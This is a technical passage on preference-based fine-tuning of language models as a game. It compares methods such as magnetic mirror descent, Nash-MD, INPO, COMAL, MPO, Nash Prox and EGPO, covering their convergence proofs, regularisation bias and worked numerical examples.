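[log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − log(π_k(y⁺)/π_k(y⁻)) − η/2]²

For a single comparison, the loss is smallest when the log-odds of winner over loser rise by η/2. But y sometimes beats y′ and sometimes loses to it, so the average target for that pair is η(P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2). When preferences form a cycle, no single policy can meet the targets for all pairs. The least-squares solution averages the targets over opponents y′ drawn from π_k, so it raises the log-probability of y by ηP(y ≻ π_k), up to a constant. Liu and colleagues point out that minimising this loss exactly is one step of mirror descent.

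### How the penalty stops the circling

The effect of the penalty is visible in the direction of the updates. In the unregularised game, the gradient at a policy π is the list of win rates P(y ≻ π). For any two policies π and π′,

Σ (π(y) − π′(y)) · (P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ π′)) = 0

This is the same cancellation that appears in the proof that π_τ is unique. If π′ is the equilibrium, the equation says that the win rates push the policy neither towards it nor away from it, only sideways. (The slow outward drift comes from taking steps of finite size.) With the penalty, the gradient gains the term −τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and the sum becomes

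−τ[KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π)]

This is negative unless the two policies are equal, so there is now an inward pull proportional to τ. Mathematicians call such a game strongly monotone.

Sokota and colleagues turned this into a convergence theorem for an algorithm they named magnetic mirror descent. The reference policy acts as the magnet. In the preference game, each update picks the policy π that maximises

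P(π ≻ π_k) − τKL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_k)

If η is at most τ/L², then after k updates the divergence KL(π_τ‖π) between the regularised equilibrium π_τ and the current policy π is at most (1/(1+ητ))^k times its starting value. The constant L bounds how quickly win rates can change when the opponent changes. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, L is 1/2 here, so the condition becomes η ≤ 4τ.

For the preference game the proof is short. Write K for KL(π_next‖π_τ) and S for KL(π_next‖π_k), the size of the step. Combining the closed form of the update with the exact equation for a rival's win rate against π_τ gives

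(1 + ητ) KL(π_τ‖π_next) ≤ KL(π_τ‖π_k) + [η√(KS) − S − ητK]

The term η√(KS) arises because the new policy responds to π_k, an outdated opponent, and not to itself. When η ≤ 4τ, the other two terms in the bracket always offset it, so the bracket is zero or negative, and dividing by 1 + ητ gives the theorem. Without the penalty, the term ητK vanishes and η√(KS) can exceed S. Sokota and colleagues note that a positive τ is necessary, since a version of their algorithm without the penalty is known to diverge or cycle at any step size.

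The exponential convergence was checked on payoff tables from the board game Diplomacy, the largest of them 50 by 50. A language model has vastly more possible responses, but the convergence rate does not depend on their number. Substituting the reference policy for the rival in the exact win-rate equation shows that the starting distance, KL(π_τ‖π_ref), is at most 1/(2τ), however many responses there are.

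A larger τ allows larger steps and makes each one more effective, but it also moves the equilibrium to which the method converges. For the three-answer game, the table compares the guaranteed convergence speed at the largest permitted step size with the quality of the final policy.

| τ | Largest η | Updates that halve the divergence | Worst-case win rate of π_τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 36.7% |
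| 0.1 | 0.4 | 18 | 47.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1,733 | 49.5% |

Cutting τ by a factor of ten makes the guaranteed convergence about a hundred times slower. More generally, Liu and colleagues show that with τ proportional to ε, the policy comes within ε of an equilibrium of the preference game in about 1/ε² updates, up to logarithmic factors. The average policy of plain mirror descent has a guarantee of the same order, so the penalty does not reduce the amount of training needed for the guarantee. With the penalty, however, the developer can discard old policies.

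### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues reached the regularised equilibrium by a different route. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first mixes the current policy with the reference:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_k(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

This is a geometric mixture, so it averages log-probabilities and not probabilities. The update then takes a mirror descent step from the mixture, with the mixture as the opponent too:

π_next(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(ηP(y ≻ π_mix))

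Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game starts from the same mixture, but its opponent is the current policy. Munos and colleagues prove that after one Nash-MD update, the divergence from π_τ is at most (1 − ητ) times its previous value plus 2η². Because of the 2η² term, a constant step size guarantees only that the policy ends up in a neighbourhood of π_τ. If the step size at update k is η = 2/(τ(k + 2)), the divergence after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

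For τ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence of 0.01 after about 80,000 updates, while the bound for magnetic mirror descent guarantees it after about 160. These are upper bounds, so they don't show that Nash-MD is slower in practice. Munos and colleagues emphasise that their guarantee does not get worse as the reference's smallest probability shrinks, whereas the earlier guarantee for MTPO, which uses the ordinary opponent, did. Liu and colleagues later removed that dependence for the ordinary opponent as well, so it came from the earlier proof and not from the update.

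Nash-MD needs shrinking steps because, with a constant step size, a policy that stops changing satisfies π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_mix)/τ), while the equation for π_τ has the policy itself in place of π_mix. The same applies to the version for language models, in which the developer sets the mixing weight β separately. A weight of 0 is plain self-play, which can stop at π_τ. A weight of 1 makes the reference the permanent opponent, so training finds the best reply to the reference. A weight in between gives a policy that is neither. In a game with only two answers, the weight makes no difference, because the better answer has the same advantage against every opponent.

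The theorem of Munos and colleagues covers the exact geometric mixture, so Wang and colleagues' objection that the mixture is an approximation without rigorous guarantees can only apply to implementations. The objection has some force there, because exact sampling from the mixture requires a normalising constant over all possible responses. Mixing the two models' probabilities one token at a time is feasible but produces a different distribution.

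Munos and colleagues also tried an opponent whose weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights. They describe this as approximating play against a mixture of past policies, as in fictitious play, without storing those policies.

### Online IPO and INPO

Calandriello and colleagues introduced Online IPO in 2024. Like iterative IPO, it applies the IPO loss to responses sampled from the current policy, but it keeps the reference in the loss fixed. With comparisons sampled from π_k, the minimiser of the loss is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(ηP(y ≻ π_k)). If training converges, π_k is the minimiser, and the formula becomes the equation for π_τ with τ = 1/η. Munos and colleagues describe Online IPO as a deep-learning version of mirror descent on the regularised game.

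Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), from Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses both the fixed reference and the current policy. It samples pairs from π_k, asks the preference model for a winner and a loser, and minimises the average of

[log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − ητ log(π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)) − (1 − ητ) log(π_k(y⁺)/π_k(y⁻)) − η/2]²

The first term is the new policy's log-odds of the winner over the loser, the only quantity that training can change. The second and third terms set a baseline for it, which is a weighted average of the log-odds under the reference and under the current policy. The last term, η/2, is the amount by which the log-odds should rise above the baseline. As in iterative IPO, wins and losses average out, and the minimiser is

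π_next(y) ∝ π_k(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(ηP(y ≻ π_k))

If ητ is 0, the reference drops out and the loss is that of iterative IPO. If ητ is 1, the current policy drops out of the baseline, and each update moves directly to the regularised game's best reply to π_k. Zhang and colleagues set ητ to 1/3, and Liu and colleagues follow them.

INPO's exact update is magnetic mirror descent with a rescaled step size. Replacing η with η/(1 − ητ) in the rule of Sokota and colleagues gives the formula above. By their theorem, each INPO update multiplies the divergence from π_τ by at most 1 − ητ, provided η is no larger than τ/(τ² + 1/4). Liu and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker result for the same update, with a factor of 1 − ητ/2 and an upper limit on η of τ/(τ² + 1/2).

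Settings for language models are far outside both limits. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues use a step size of η = 500 with τ at about 0.00067, but the wider limit allows a step size of only about 0.0027 at that τ. Their more cautious setting uses η = 10 with τ = 0.033, and this step size is still 75 times the wider limit for that τ.

The excess could matter if preferences cycle. Suppose three answers beat one another in a circle by equal majorities, with a uniform reference and ητ = 1/3. The equilibrium is then the even mixture. In a linear approximation, exact INPO updates return to it after a small disturbance only if each majority is below 1/2 + 1.29/η, which is 63% for η = 10 and 50.3% for η = 500. The majorities in the Sunday example are two to one, so exact updates at either setting would move the policy away from the equilibrium despite the penalty.

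Real training does not carry out exact updates. At η = 500, minimising the loss exactly would raise the log-odds of a response that always wins, relative to one that always loses, by 250 in a single round. One pass over the data at a low learning rate probably moves the policy much less. The learning rate then partly determines the effective step size, and no theorem described here covers that case.

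### The two KL terms

The rule of Sokota and colleagues has two KL terms. KL(π‖π_ref) penalises distance from a fixed policy, so it still applies at the end of training and shifts the policy that training reaches. The other term, KL(π‖π_k), penalises distance from the previous policy. Once updates no longer change the policy, this divergence and its gradient are zero, so the term does not affect where the policy can stop changing.

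The earlier two-answer example shows the difference. People prefer answer a to answer b 60% of the time, and the starting model gives answer a 10% of the time. If the only KL term is the one towards the previous policy, each update with η = 0.3 adds 0.03 to the log-odds of a. After 227 updates, the policy gives answer a 99% of the time, and further updates move it towards 100%. Dividing η by ten makes this ten times slower, but the policy still approaches 100%. With an added penalty of τ = 0.1 towards the starting model, the policy stops at 23%, whatever the step size.

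The distinction is clear only when training runs to the end. After 33 updates without a reference penalty, the policy in this example also gives answer a 23% of the time. In a game with two answers, stopping after k updates has exactly the same effect as a penalty of τ = 1/(kη) towards the starting model. A method with no penalty may therefore behave like a regularised one in a short training run.

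The notation is also confusing. Ye and colleagues write 1/η for the weight on distance from the initial model, while Liu and colleagues use the same symbol for what they call the KL regularisation strength of several methods. In iterative IPO it only limits the step, but in INPO it also determines the penalty, because ητ is fixed at 1/3.

The table lists the methods by the game they solve. The last column assumes exact updates and a suitable step size.

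| Method | Opponent | Fixed reference | Game | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | current policy | no | preference game | average iterate |
| SPPO | current policy | no | preference game | average iterate, approximately |
| Iterative IPO | current policy | no | preference game | average iterate |
| Magnetic mirror descent | current policy | yes | regularised game | last iterate, geometrically |
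| Nash-MD | mixture of current policy and reference | yes | regularised game | last iterate, at a rate of 1/T |
| Online IPO | current policy | yes | regularised game | last iterate, in its mirror descent form |
| INPO | current policy | yes | regularised game | last iterate, geometrically |

A fixed penalty is one way to make the last iterate converge. Optimistic and extragradient methods, which correct each update for the opponent's expected next move, can do so in the preference game itself.

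### A test on the cyclic game

Liu and colleagues ran several of these methods on the three-answer game with η = 0.3, once with exact gradients and once with enough sampled comparisons per update to keep the noise small.

Iterative IPO and SPPO circled the equilibrium while moving away from it, much as mirror descent did with exact gradients. Iterative DPO, which in each round fits the policy to new comparisons as if they followed a Bradley-Terry model, jumped between policies that each give one answer almost every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that after each round, the next batch of comparisons favours the answer that beats the current one, so the policy keeps moving around the cycle.

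INPO, with τ = 0.1, settled at a point with a constant duality gap. In theory, that point is π_τ, whose gap in this game is about 0.058. The step size of 0.3 is above the limit of 0.196 that Liu and colleagues' theorem gives for this τ, but below the limit of 0.385 that follows from Sokota and colleagues' theorem. Liu and colleagues' method, COMAL, which periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, was the only one to reach the equilibrium. Its gap fell to around 10⁻¹¹ within 5,000 updates.

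The test confirms the theory where it already makes exact predictions, on a game built to contain a strong cycle. It omits Nash-MD and Online IPO, and it uses a single τ for INPO, although a value of 0.01 would have left a much smaller gap, with slower convergence.

The errors also differ greatly in size. A policy that almost always gives one answer, as iterative DPO's does, loses 80% to 90% of its comparisons to the best rival in this game. For a developer who can deploy only the final policy, the penalty reduces the possible loss from 30–40 percentage points to about three.

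## Can moving the reference policy remove the bias?

In theory, moving the reference policy can remove the bias. A developer solves the regularised game, makes its equilibrium the new reference policy, and repeats. The policies then converge to a Nash equilibrium of the preference game, even if τ stays fixed. The bias disappears because the penalty measures distance from the latest reference, and that distance shrinks to zero as the policy converges.

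In the earlier two-answer example, where people prefer answer a to answer b 60% of the time and τ is 0.1, training with a fixed reference raises the probability of a from 10% to at most 23%. If the 23% policy becomes the reference, a second round raises the probability to 45%, and a third to 69%. After seven rounds in total, it is above 99%.

Each round multiplies the odds by exp(δ/τ), so n rounds multiply them by exp(nδ/τ). A single round with a penalty of τ/n has the same effect. This equivalence also holds in ordinary RLHF with a fixed reward model, because the scores there do not depend on an opponent. In those settings, moving the reference amounts to weakening the penalty gradually. When preferences cycle, moving the reference and weakening the penalty give different policies.

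### From optimisation theory to language models

The general technique is the proximal-point method, which dates from work by Martinet in 1970 and Rockafellar in 1976. It replaces a hard problem with a series of easier ones, each with a penalty for moving away from the previous solution. Liu and colleagues adapt Nemirovski's 2004 version, the conceptual prox method. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the approach is more a concept than a practical algorithm because solving one of the penalised games exactly can be as hard as solving the original.

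Researchers on game-playing AI made moving the reference policy practical by solving each penalised game approximately with many small updates. Perolat and colleagues used this method in 2021 for games with hidden information, and in 2022 for a system that plays the board game Stratego. Abe and colleagues published a related method in 2024, which Wang and colleagues cite for the rule of replacing the reference after a fixed number of updates.

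Some language-model developers already move the reference for other reasons. Liu and colleagues point out that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps during training. That training maximised a reward, which Liu and colleagues propose replacing with a win rate to turn the procedure into a solver for the preference game.

### Why every round moves closer

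Let π_t be the reference in one round and π_next the regularised equilibrium that the round produces. Let π★ be any Nash equilibrium that uses only responses the original model can give. The exact equation for a rival's win rate against a regularised equilibrium holds for every such rival, including π★:

P(π★ ≻ π_next) = 1/2 + τ[KL(π★‖π_t) − KL(π_next‖π_t) − KL(π★‖π_next)]

Rearranging it gives

KL(π★‖π_t) − KL(π★‖π_next) = KL(π_next‖π_t) + [P(π★ ≻ π_next) − 1/2]/τ

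The left side is the policy's progress toward π★ in the round. Neither term on the right can be negative, the first because it is a divergence and the second because π★ wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent. The policy therefore never moves away from π★, and it moves strictly closer unless it stops changing. Liu and colleagues prove this as an inequality, without the second term.

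The proof works for any positive τ, so the developer does not have to reduce the penalty over time and can change it between rounds. A large τ only makes the steps smaller.

Mirror descent, which circles outwards in cyclic games, differs from this method in a single detail. The result of a proximal round satisfies

π_next(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_next)/τ)

Mirror descent with a step size of 1/τ has the same formula as a proximal round, except that the opponent in the exponent is the current policy, π_t. It can therefore compute the next policy directly from the formula. In a proximal round, the opponent is the next policy itself, so finding it requires solving a game.

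Adding up the progress over all rounds shows that the steps KL(π_next‖π_t) sum to at most the divergence of π★ from the original model. This bound is finite, so the steps must shrink to zero.

The same equation identifies the limit if there are several equilibria and at least one of them gives every response positive probability. Every response then wins exactly half of its comparisons against each equilibrium, so the second term on the right is always zero and each round reduces the divergence from every equilibrium by the same amount. Only the limit's divergence falls to zero, so the limit must be the equilibrium with the smallest divergence from the original model. This is also the limit of π_τ as τ goes to zero. The original model therefore still determines which equilibrium training reaches, even though it stopped being the reference after the first round.

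### What happens in a cycle

The next table follows the three-answer game in which b beats a, c beats b and a beats c. The first rows use τ = 0.1 and replace the reference after each round. The last row before the equilibrium is a single round with half that penalty. (The figures are new calculations from the fixed-point equation.)

| Policy | a | b | c | Divergence of π★ from the policy | Worst-case win rate |
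|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.1220 | 36.0% |
| After round 1 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.445 | 0.0211 | 47.1% |
| After round 2 | 0.359 | 0.239 | 0.402 | 0.0042 | 47.5% |
| After round 3 | 0.380 | 0.258 | 0.362 | 0.0008 | 49.3% |
| One round with τ = 0.05 | 0.320 | 0.266 | 0.414 | 0.0061 | 48.2% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.364 | 0 | 50.0% |

Two rounds at τ = 0.1 do not give the same policy as one round at τ = 0.05. Multiplying out the formula for a round shows why. After n rounds, the policy is proportional to

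π_ref(y) · exp(nP(y ≻ π̄)/τ)

where π_ref is the original model and π̄ is the equal mixture of the policies that the n rounds produced. It is the best reply to that mixture under a penalty of τ/n. A single round with a penalty of τ/n instead gives a policy that is the best reply to itself. The difference matters only in a cycle, where the value of an answer depends on what the opponent plays.

The second round cuts the divergence by a factor of five but improves the worst-case win rate by less than half a percentage point. The policy had been giving c too often. It now gives b too rarely, and a rival that always answers a exploits this. The proof guarantees only that the divergence falls, so a developer who tracks the win rate against the best rival may see little change for a round even when the method is working.

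### Distance from the original model

After n rounds with a moving reference, the odds between two responses can differ from their odds under the original model by a factor of up to exp(n/τ), compared with exp(1/τ) for a fixed reference. The first factor grows without bound as n increases, so the original model no longer limits where training can end.

The earlier example was a 300-token response that the original model almost never gives. With τ at 0.00067, it needed an advantage of about 20 percentage points to become common. This threshold falls to 10 points after two exact rounds and to less than seven after three. A response that people prefer 58% of the time would still almost never appear after the second round, but the policy would give it almost every time after the third.

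That is what a developer wants if the preference model rates the response correctly. If the model overrates it by eight points, three rounds are enough to make the policy depend on the error, and a fixed reference at the same τ would have prevented this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the concern that the policy may drift too far and respond with benchmark tests of their trained models.

### COMAL

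COMAL is a recipe that works with any solver for the regularised game. The version that Liu and colleagues train uses INPO as the solver:

1. Set both the reference and the current policy to the original model.
2. Sample responses from the current policy, ask the preference model which are better, and minimise the INPO loss. Repeat this for a set number of updates, keeping the reference fixed.
3. Make the current policy the new reference and return to step 2.

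The language-model experiments divide about 60,000 prompts into six parts and train on one part per iteration. They replace the reference policy every six iterations, after one full pass over the prompts, and train for 18 iterations, so each run has only three rounds.

The number of updates per round matters more than it appears to from the recipe. At the start of a round, the current policy and the reference are the same, so the INPO loss is identical to that of iterative IPO. If the developer replaced the reference after every update, COMAL would become iterative IPO and spiral outwards in a cyclic game. Liu and colleagues advise against this because it makes training unstable.

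Liu and colleagues tested the three-answer game with η = 0.3 and τ = 0.1. In a linear approximation around the equilibrium for these settings, the policy drifts away from the equilibrium if a round has ten updates or fewer and converges if it has 11 or more. They used 25, which brings the policy about 12% closer to the equilibrium each round, compared with 57% if each round is solved exactly. Their 200 rounds were still more than enough.

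The language-model version also departs from the theory in how it chooses the responses to compare. The INPO loss has the right minimiser if the two responses in each comparison are independent samples from the current policy. But Liu and colleagues sample five responses per prompt and train on the best and the worst, as Zhang and colleagues did for INPO. This gives a clearer signal per prompt but changes what the loss optimises.

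Liu and colleagues also change the penalty between rounds. Training on Llama-3 degraded quickly after six iterations at τ ≈ 0.00067, so they raised τ to 0.033 for the second and third rounds. In a two-answer game, exact rounds with different penalties combine by adding their values of 1/τ. Here the total is 1,500 + 30 + 30 = 1,560, equivalent to one round at τ ≈ 0.00064. By this measure, the last two rounds add only 4% to the effect of the first. They could contribute more if preferences cycle, or if the first round ended far from its equilibrium. On Qwen2.5, where training was stable, they kept τ at 0.00067 throughout, and three exact rounds would be equivalent to one at about 0.00022.

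### MPO

Wang and colleagues' method, Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), has the same outer loop but uses reinforcement learning inside each round. Each update samples one response from the current policy and one from an opponent, and the reward is the preference model's probability that the first is better. The objective has the same two KL terms as magnetic mirror descent. Wang and colleagues take several gradient steps per batch and reduce the step size towards zero over the round. At a fixed interval, they replace both the reference and the opponent with the current policy.

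The theory behind MPO requires the opponent to be the current policy, which changes at every update. In the implementation, the opponent is the same frozen model as the reference, so the developer has to keep only one extra model in memory. Wang and colleagues say that this captures "the key insight" of their theorem, but it changes the problem that a round solves. With the opponent fixed at π_t, the inner loop maximises

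P(π ≻ π_t) − τKL(π‖π_t)

and the solution is proportional to π_t(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/τ). This is one step of ordinary mirror descent with a step size of 1/τ. The more accurately the inner loop solves its problem, the closer MPO comes to a method whose last iterate does not converge in cyclic games.

Near the equilibrium of the three-answer game, with τ = 0.1, an exact proximal round reduces the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of 2.3, while an exact round against the frozen opponent increases it by the same factor. Both figures are weak evidence about performance on ordinary prompts, where cycles may be rare or weak. If one answer beats all the others, responding to an outdated opponent does little harm, and in a game with only two answers it does none.

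Wang and colleagues report penalty strengths of 0.2 and 0.3, but these are not on the same scale as τ. Their pseudocode gives the win probability as a reward at every token, so the rewards for a long response add up to much more than one win.

### Keeping a second, fixed reference

Tiapkin and colleagues use a moving reference for a different purpose. They use the proximal-point method to more reliably reach the equilibrium of the regularised game whose reference is the original model, so the regularisation bias remains.

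They point out that most convergence proofs treat the policy as a list of probabilities that an update can change freely, whereas real training changes the weights of a network. They analyse self-play by policy gradient on these weights and show that, for pairs of sampled responses, it has the same gradients as Online IPO. This method converges if τ is large enough relative to how strongly the policy reacts to changes in the weights and how steep the objective is when the policy is far from optimal. They do not know whether training needs this condition or only their proof does.

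A second penalty removes the condition. In each outer round, the objective subtracts τ times the policy's divergence from the original model and τ/s times its divergence from the previous round's result, where s is the step size of the outer loop. The two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty with coefficient τ(1 + 1/s) towards a geometric mixture of the two models. With a small enough s, this penalty is as strong as the inner solver requires. As in magnetic mirror descent, only the penalty towards the original model, which stays fixed, affects the final policy.

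If π_k is the policy after k outer rounds, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that

KL(π_τ‖π_k) ≤ (1 + s/2)^−k · KL(π_τ‖π_ref) + 2ε/τ²

ε measures how far each inner solution is from satisfying its equilibrium condition. A larger s reduces the number of outer rounds but weakens the extra penalty, which makes each inner game harder to solve. For a policy with one adjustable parameter per response and no prompts, reaching an error of ε in the regularised game takes about 1/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. For the more general class of networks in the analysis, it takes about 1/ε⁴ comparisons.

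The practical version, Nash Prox, has no separate rounds. The second reference is a moving average of the network's past weights, which moves slightly toward the current policy at every update. Tiapkin and colleagues found that slowing this average as training goes on helps.

The first test of Nash Prox used an artificial game with randomly generated contexts and preferences that no Bradley-Terry model fits. Averaged over 25 runs, Nash Prox came closer to the regularised equilibrium than Online IPO, Online DPO, Nash-MD and EGPO, the extragradient method of Zhou and colleagues. In the second test, Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, was fine-tuned and a larger Gemma model judged the results. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons against the model before preference training, 56.3% against Online IPO and 53.4% against Online DPO, with margins of error of at most 1.7 percentage points.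 This test left out Nash-MD and EGPO because each would have needed an estimated 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

The win over Online IPO is evidence that a slowly moving second reference helps training, but not about bias, because both methods aim at the equilibrium of a regularised game with a fixed reference. The judge was also a different model from the one that supplied the preferences during training, so the test does not measure distance from either equilibrium.

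### Stopping the inner solver early

No developer can solve a regularised game over all possible texts exactly, so developers need a guarantee that covers approximate solutions. Liu and colleagues present their guarantee for approximate solutions as their main theoretical advance over MPO. They write that Wang and colleagues' two convergence theorems require exact solutions, which would take infinitely many updates per round. But Wang and colleagues write that a further theorem in their appendix covers approximate solutions. Liu and colleagues do not mention that theorem in their comparison, so they do not establish that their guarantee was the first.

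One of the two theorems they cite concerns replacing the reference at a fixed interval. Wang and colleagues note that a round gets close to the regularised equilibrium when the interval is "sufficiently large". The theorem needs some such condition because, with an interval of one update, the method is mirror descent, whose last iterate moves away from the equilibrium in a cyclic game.

Liu et al. also write that the methods of Perolat et al. and Abe et al. need exact solutions. The claim about Abe et al. is hard to reconcile with Wang et al., who cite them for the fixed interval, because a fixed interval generally stops the solver before it finishes.

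Liu and colleagues' theorem allows an error in every round, but the errors must shrink quickly. In round t, the divergence of the returned policy from the exact solution must be at most c²/(9t⁴), where c is a constant that depends on the game. The fourth power comes from the decrease proof, in which an error of ε can undo progress in proportion to √ε. The condition therefore limits the lost progress in round t to an amount proportional to 1/t², and these amounts have a finite sum. With INPO-style updates, the number of updates needed per round grows only with the logarithm of t.

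The theorem's weak point is its constant c, which equals p/exp((D + 2)/p), where p is the smallest probability that a suitable equilibrium gives to any response and D is a bound on the distance from the original model. For the three-answer game, p is 3/11 and D is about 4.8, so c is about 4 × 10⁻¹² and the first round has to be accurate to a divergence of about 10⁻²⁴. Known convergence rates guarantee that accuracy after about 1,700 updates, though 25 updates per round were enough in the test. For a language model, p could be as small as e^−300, and the number of updates that the theorem requires grows at least in proportion to 1/p. The theorem proves that approximate solutions can be good enough in principle, but it doesn't give developers a usable rule for when to stop updating.

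The method of Tiapkin and colleagues can tolerate a constant error because the fixed penalty keeps pulling the policy towards the same π_τ, so the effect of old errors fades. The remaining effect is the term 2ε/τ² in their bound. If a developer removes the fixed reference to get rid of the bias, this pull disappears and errors can accumulate from round to round.

### Does some equilibrium have to use every response?

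Liu and colleagues assume that at least one Nash equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the original model can produce. They call this assumption mild and much weaker than the one in earlier papers, that the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the original model's stays bounded.

The assumption that an equilibrium uses every response is a strong one about preferences. Every response that an equilibrium uses wins exactly half of its comparisons against that equilibrium, so under this assumption every response would have to tie with the equilibrium policy. A language model gives positive probability to practically every sequence of tokens, so these responses include random characters and answers to some other question. The assumption is false if people always reject even one of them.

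Even the two-answer example violates it, because the equilibrium never gives answer b. The earlier papers' condition fails there too, since the probability of b falls towards zero.

The assumption would be implausible even without the nonsense. Suppose the margins between n answers are independent and each is equally likely to favour either side. If n is even, an equilibrium that uses all the answers exists with probability zero. If n is odd, the equations for such an equilibrium have one solution, up to scale. Reversing all the margins of one answer changes only the sign of that answer's entry in the solution, so all 2^(n−1) patterns of signs are equally likely. The solution can be scaled to a probability distribution only if all its entries have the same sign, which has a chance of one in four for three answers and about one in a million for 21.

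The assumption is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Wang and colleagues state their theorem for exact solutions without it, requiring only that the original model gives every response positive probability. For a finite number of responses, a short argument confirms that this is enough. (It is a new proof, put together from standard results.)

A 1956 theorem by Tucker implies that some equilibrium π★ wins strictly more than half of its comparisons against every response it does not use. We can apply the equation for a round's progress to this π★ and sum over all rounds. The total progress is finite, so the probability that the policies give to the unused responses also has a finite sum and therefore goes to zero. The divergence of π★ from the policy never rises, so the responses that π★ uses keep a probability above some fixed level. Because the steps shrink to zero, the win rate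 of each of these responses against the current policy must approach 1/2.

Let π̂ be any limit point of the sequence of policies. It ties with every response that π★ uses. If we replace π★ with π̂ in the equation for progress, only the responses that π★ doesn't use can contribute a negative term, and their total effect over all remaining rounds goes to zero. So once the policies come close to π̂ in a late enough round, they stay close, and the whole sequence converges to π̂. An unused response that won more than half of its comparisons against π̂ would gain probability in every late round, which is impossible if its probability goes to zero. Therefore no response beats π̂, and it is a Nash equilibrium.

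The proof covers only exact rounds. The guarantee for approximate rounds depends more heavily on the assumption, because the constant c contains the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives to any response. If the equilibrium gives even one response zero probability, the permitted error is also zero. Liu and colleagues' theorem therefore does not guarantee that COMAL converges for realistic preferences over text when each round stops early, although the two-answer example and the exact case suggest that leaving out bad responses does not itself prevent convergence.

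## Can the penalty be shrunk or dropped?

A developer can shrink the penalty until the bias it causes is below any chosen level, or drop it and correct each update for the opponent's likely next move. In theory, either approach brings the final policy close to a Nash equilibrium of the preference game without updating the reference policy. A smaller penalty slows training, but the number of updates needed has a known upper limit. Training without a penalty can take far fewer or far more updates than that limit, depending on the preferences.

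### Setting τ from the permitted error

The duality gap of π_τ is at most 2τ log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability the reference gives any response. Zhou and colleagues use a uniform reference over |Y| responses, so log(1/p_min) = log |Y|. To reach a duality gap of ε, they set τ = ε/(4 log |Y|). The penalty then contributes at most ε/2 to the gap, which leaves ε/2 for training error.

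A small τ slows convergence. Magnetic mirror descent needs on the order of 1/(ητ) updates, and its step size η can be at most 4τ, so the number of updates grows as 1/ε².

With 100 responses and a permitted gap of 0.01, which lets the best rival win at most 50.5% of comparisons, the rule gives a τ of about 0.00054. The guarantee for magnetic mirror descent then requires about 11 million updates. These and the other worked figures below are new calculations from the published formulas. If η could stay fixed while τ shrinks, the number of updates would grow only as 1/ε.

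### EGPO's two-step update

EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, allows a fixed step size by computing a provisional next policy and using it as the opponent. It simplifies an earlier algorithm by Cen and colleagues, which needed a separate policy for each player. One update has two steps:

π_half(y) ∝ π_k(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(ηP(y ≻ π_k))

π_next(y) ∝ π_k(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(ηP(y ≻ π_half))

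The first step is INPO's exact update. The second step starts again from π_k but measures win rates against π_half. An exact proximal step would use π_next as the opponent, and π_half is an estimate of π_next that takes little compute. This two-step scheme is an extragradient method.

A short calculation shows why the look-ahead helps. Take the logarithm of the second step, subtract the equilibrium condition for π_τ, and average the result over π_half and over π_τ. The win rates cancel in the difference between the two averages, as they did in the proof that π_τ is unique, which leaves

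KL(π_τ‖π_next) = (1 − ητ)KL(π_τ‖π_k) + KL(π_half‖π_next) − (1 − ητ)KL(π_half‖π_k) − ητKL(π_half‖π_τ)

The only harmful term is KL(π_half‖π_next), the error in the look-ahead. The two policies differ only because their opponents differ. Standard inequalities bound this error by (η²/4)KL(π_half‖π_k). If η²/4 is at most 1 − ητ, the third term offsets the error, and every update multiplies the divergence from π_τ by at most 1 − ητ. A step size of 1 meets this condition for any τ up to 0.75.

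Zhou and colleagues prove the same factor, but only for η up to 1/(τ + 2|Y| + 1), which is about 0.005 for 100 responses. The calculation above shows that exact updates don't need a limit that depends on the number of responses. In the example with 100 responses, EGPO reaches a gap of 0.01 in about 24,000 updates with η = 1, but would need almost five million at their limit. Each update measures win rates twice, so 24,000 updates require as many measurements as 48,000 ordinary ones.

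The required τ is much smaller for a language model. Suppose the least likely response that matters has a probability of e^−300 under the reference, and the developer wants to lose at most one percentage point to any rival. The rule then gives a τ of about 0.000017, a fortieth of the 0.00067 that Liu and colleagues used. At that value, EGPO needs around 940,000 exact updates, while Liu and colleagues' training run had 18 iterations. A larger τ meets this target if the developer cares only about rivals closer to the reference.

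Noise in the estimated win rates also limits how far τ can shrink. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the estimates have variance σ², the remaining divergence from π_τ is at most about 4σ² log(3|Y|)/τ, so cutting τ tenfold makes the bound ten times larger. By the same bound, a duality gap of ε requires σ² of order ε³, or about 1/ε³ comparisons for each response at each update. The 1/ε result applies only when the win rates are exact.

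Zhou and colleagues simulated exact updates at several penalty strengths, using the same step size for each method. EGPO's advantage was largest at τ = 0.01, where the regularised game was most like the original one. At larger values, ordinary mirror descent did about as well. They plotted the gap in the regularised game, so the simulations confirm the convergence speed but do not measure the bias from the penalty.

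### One gradient step and no inner loop

Most methods in this literature define the next policy as the minimiser of a loss. Approaching that minimiser takes many gradient steps, so each update contains an inner loop. If the loop stops early, the errors can accumulate over updates. EGPO avoids the inner loop because its update is a single gradient step.

In terms of logits θ, the first half of the update is

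θ_half = θ_k − ητ[θ_k − θ_ref − P(· ≻ π_k)/τ]

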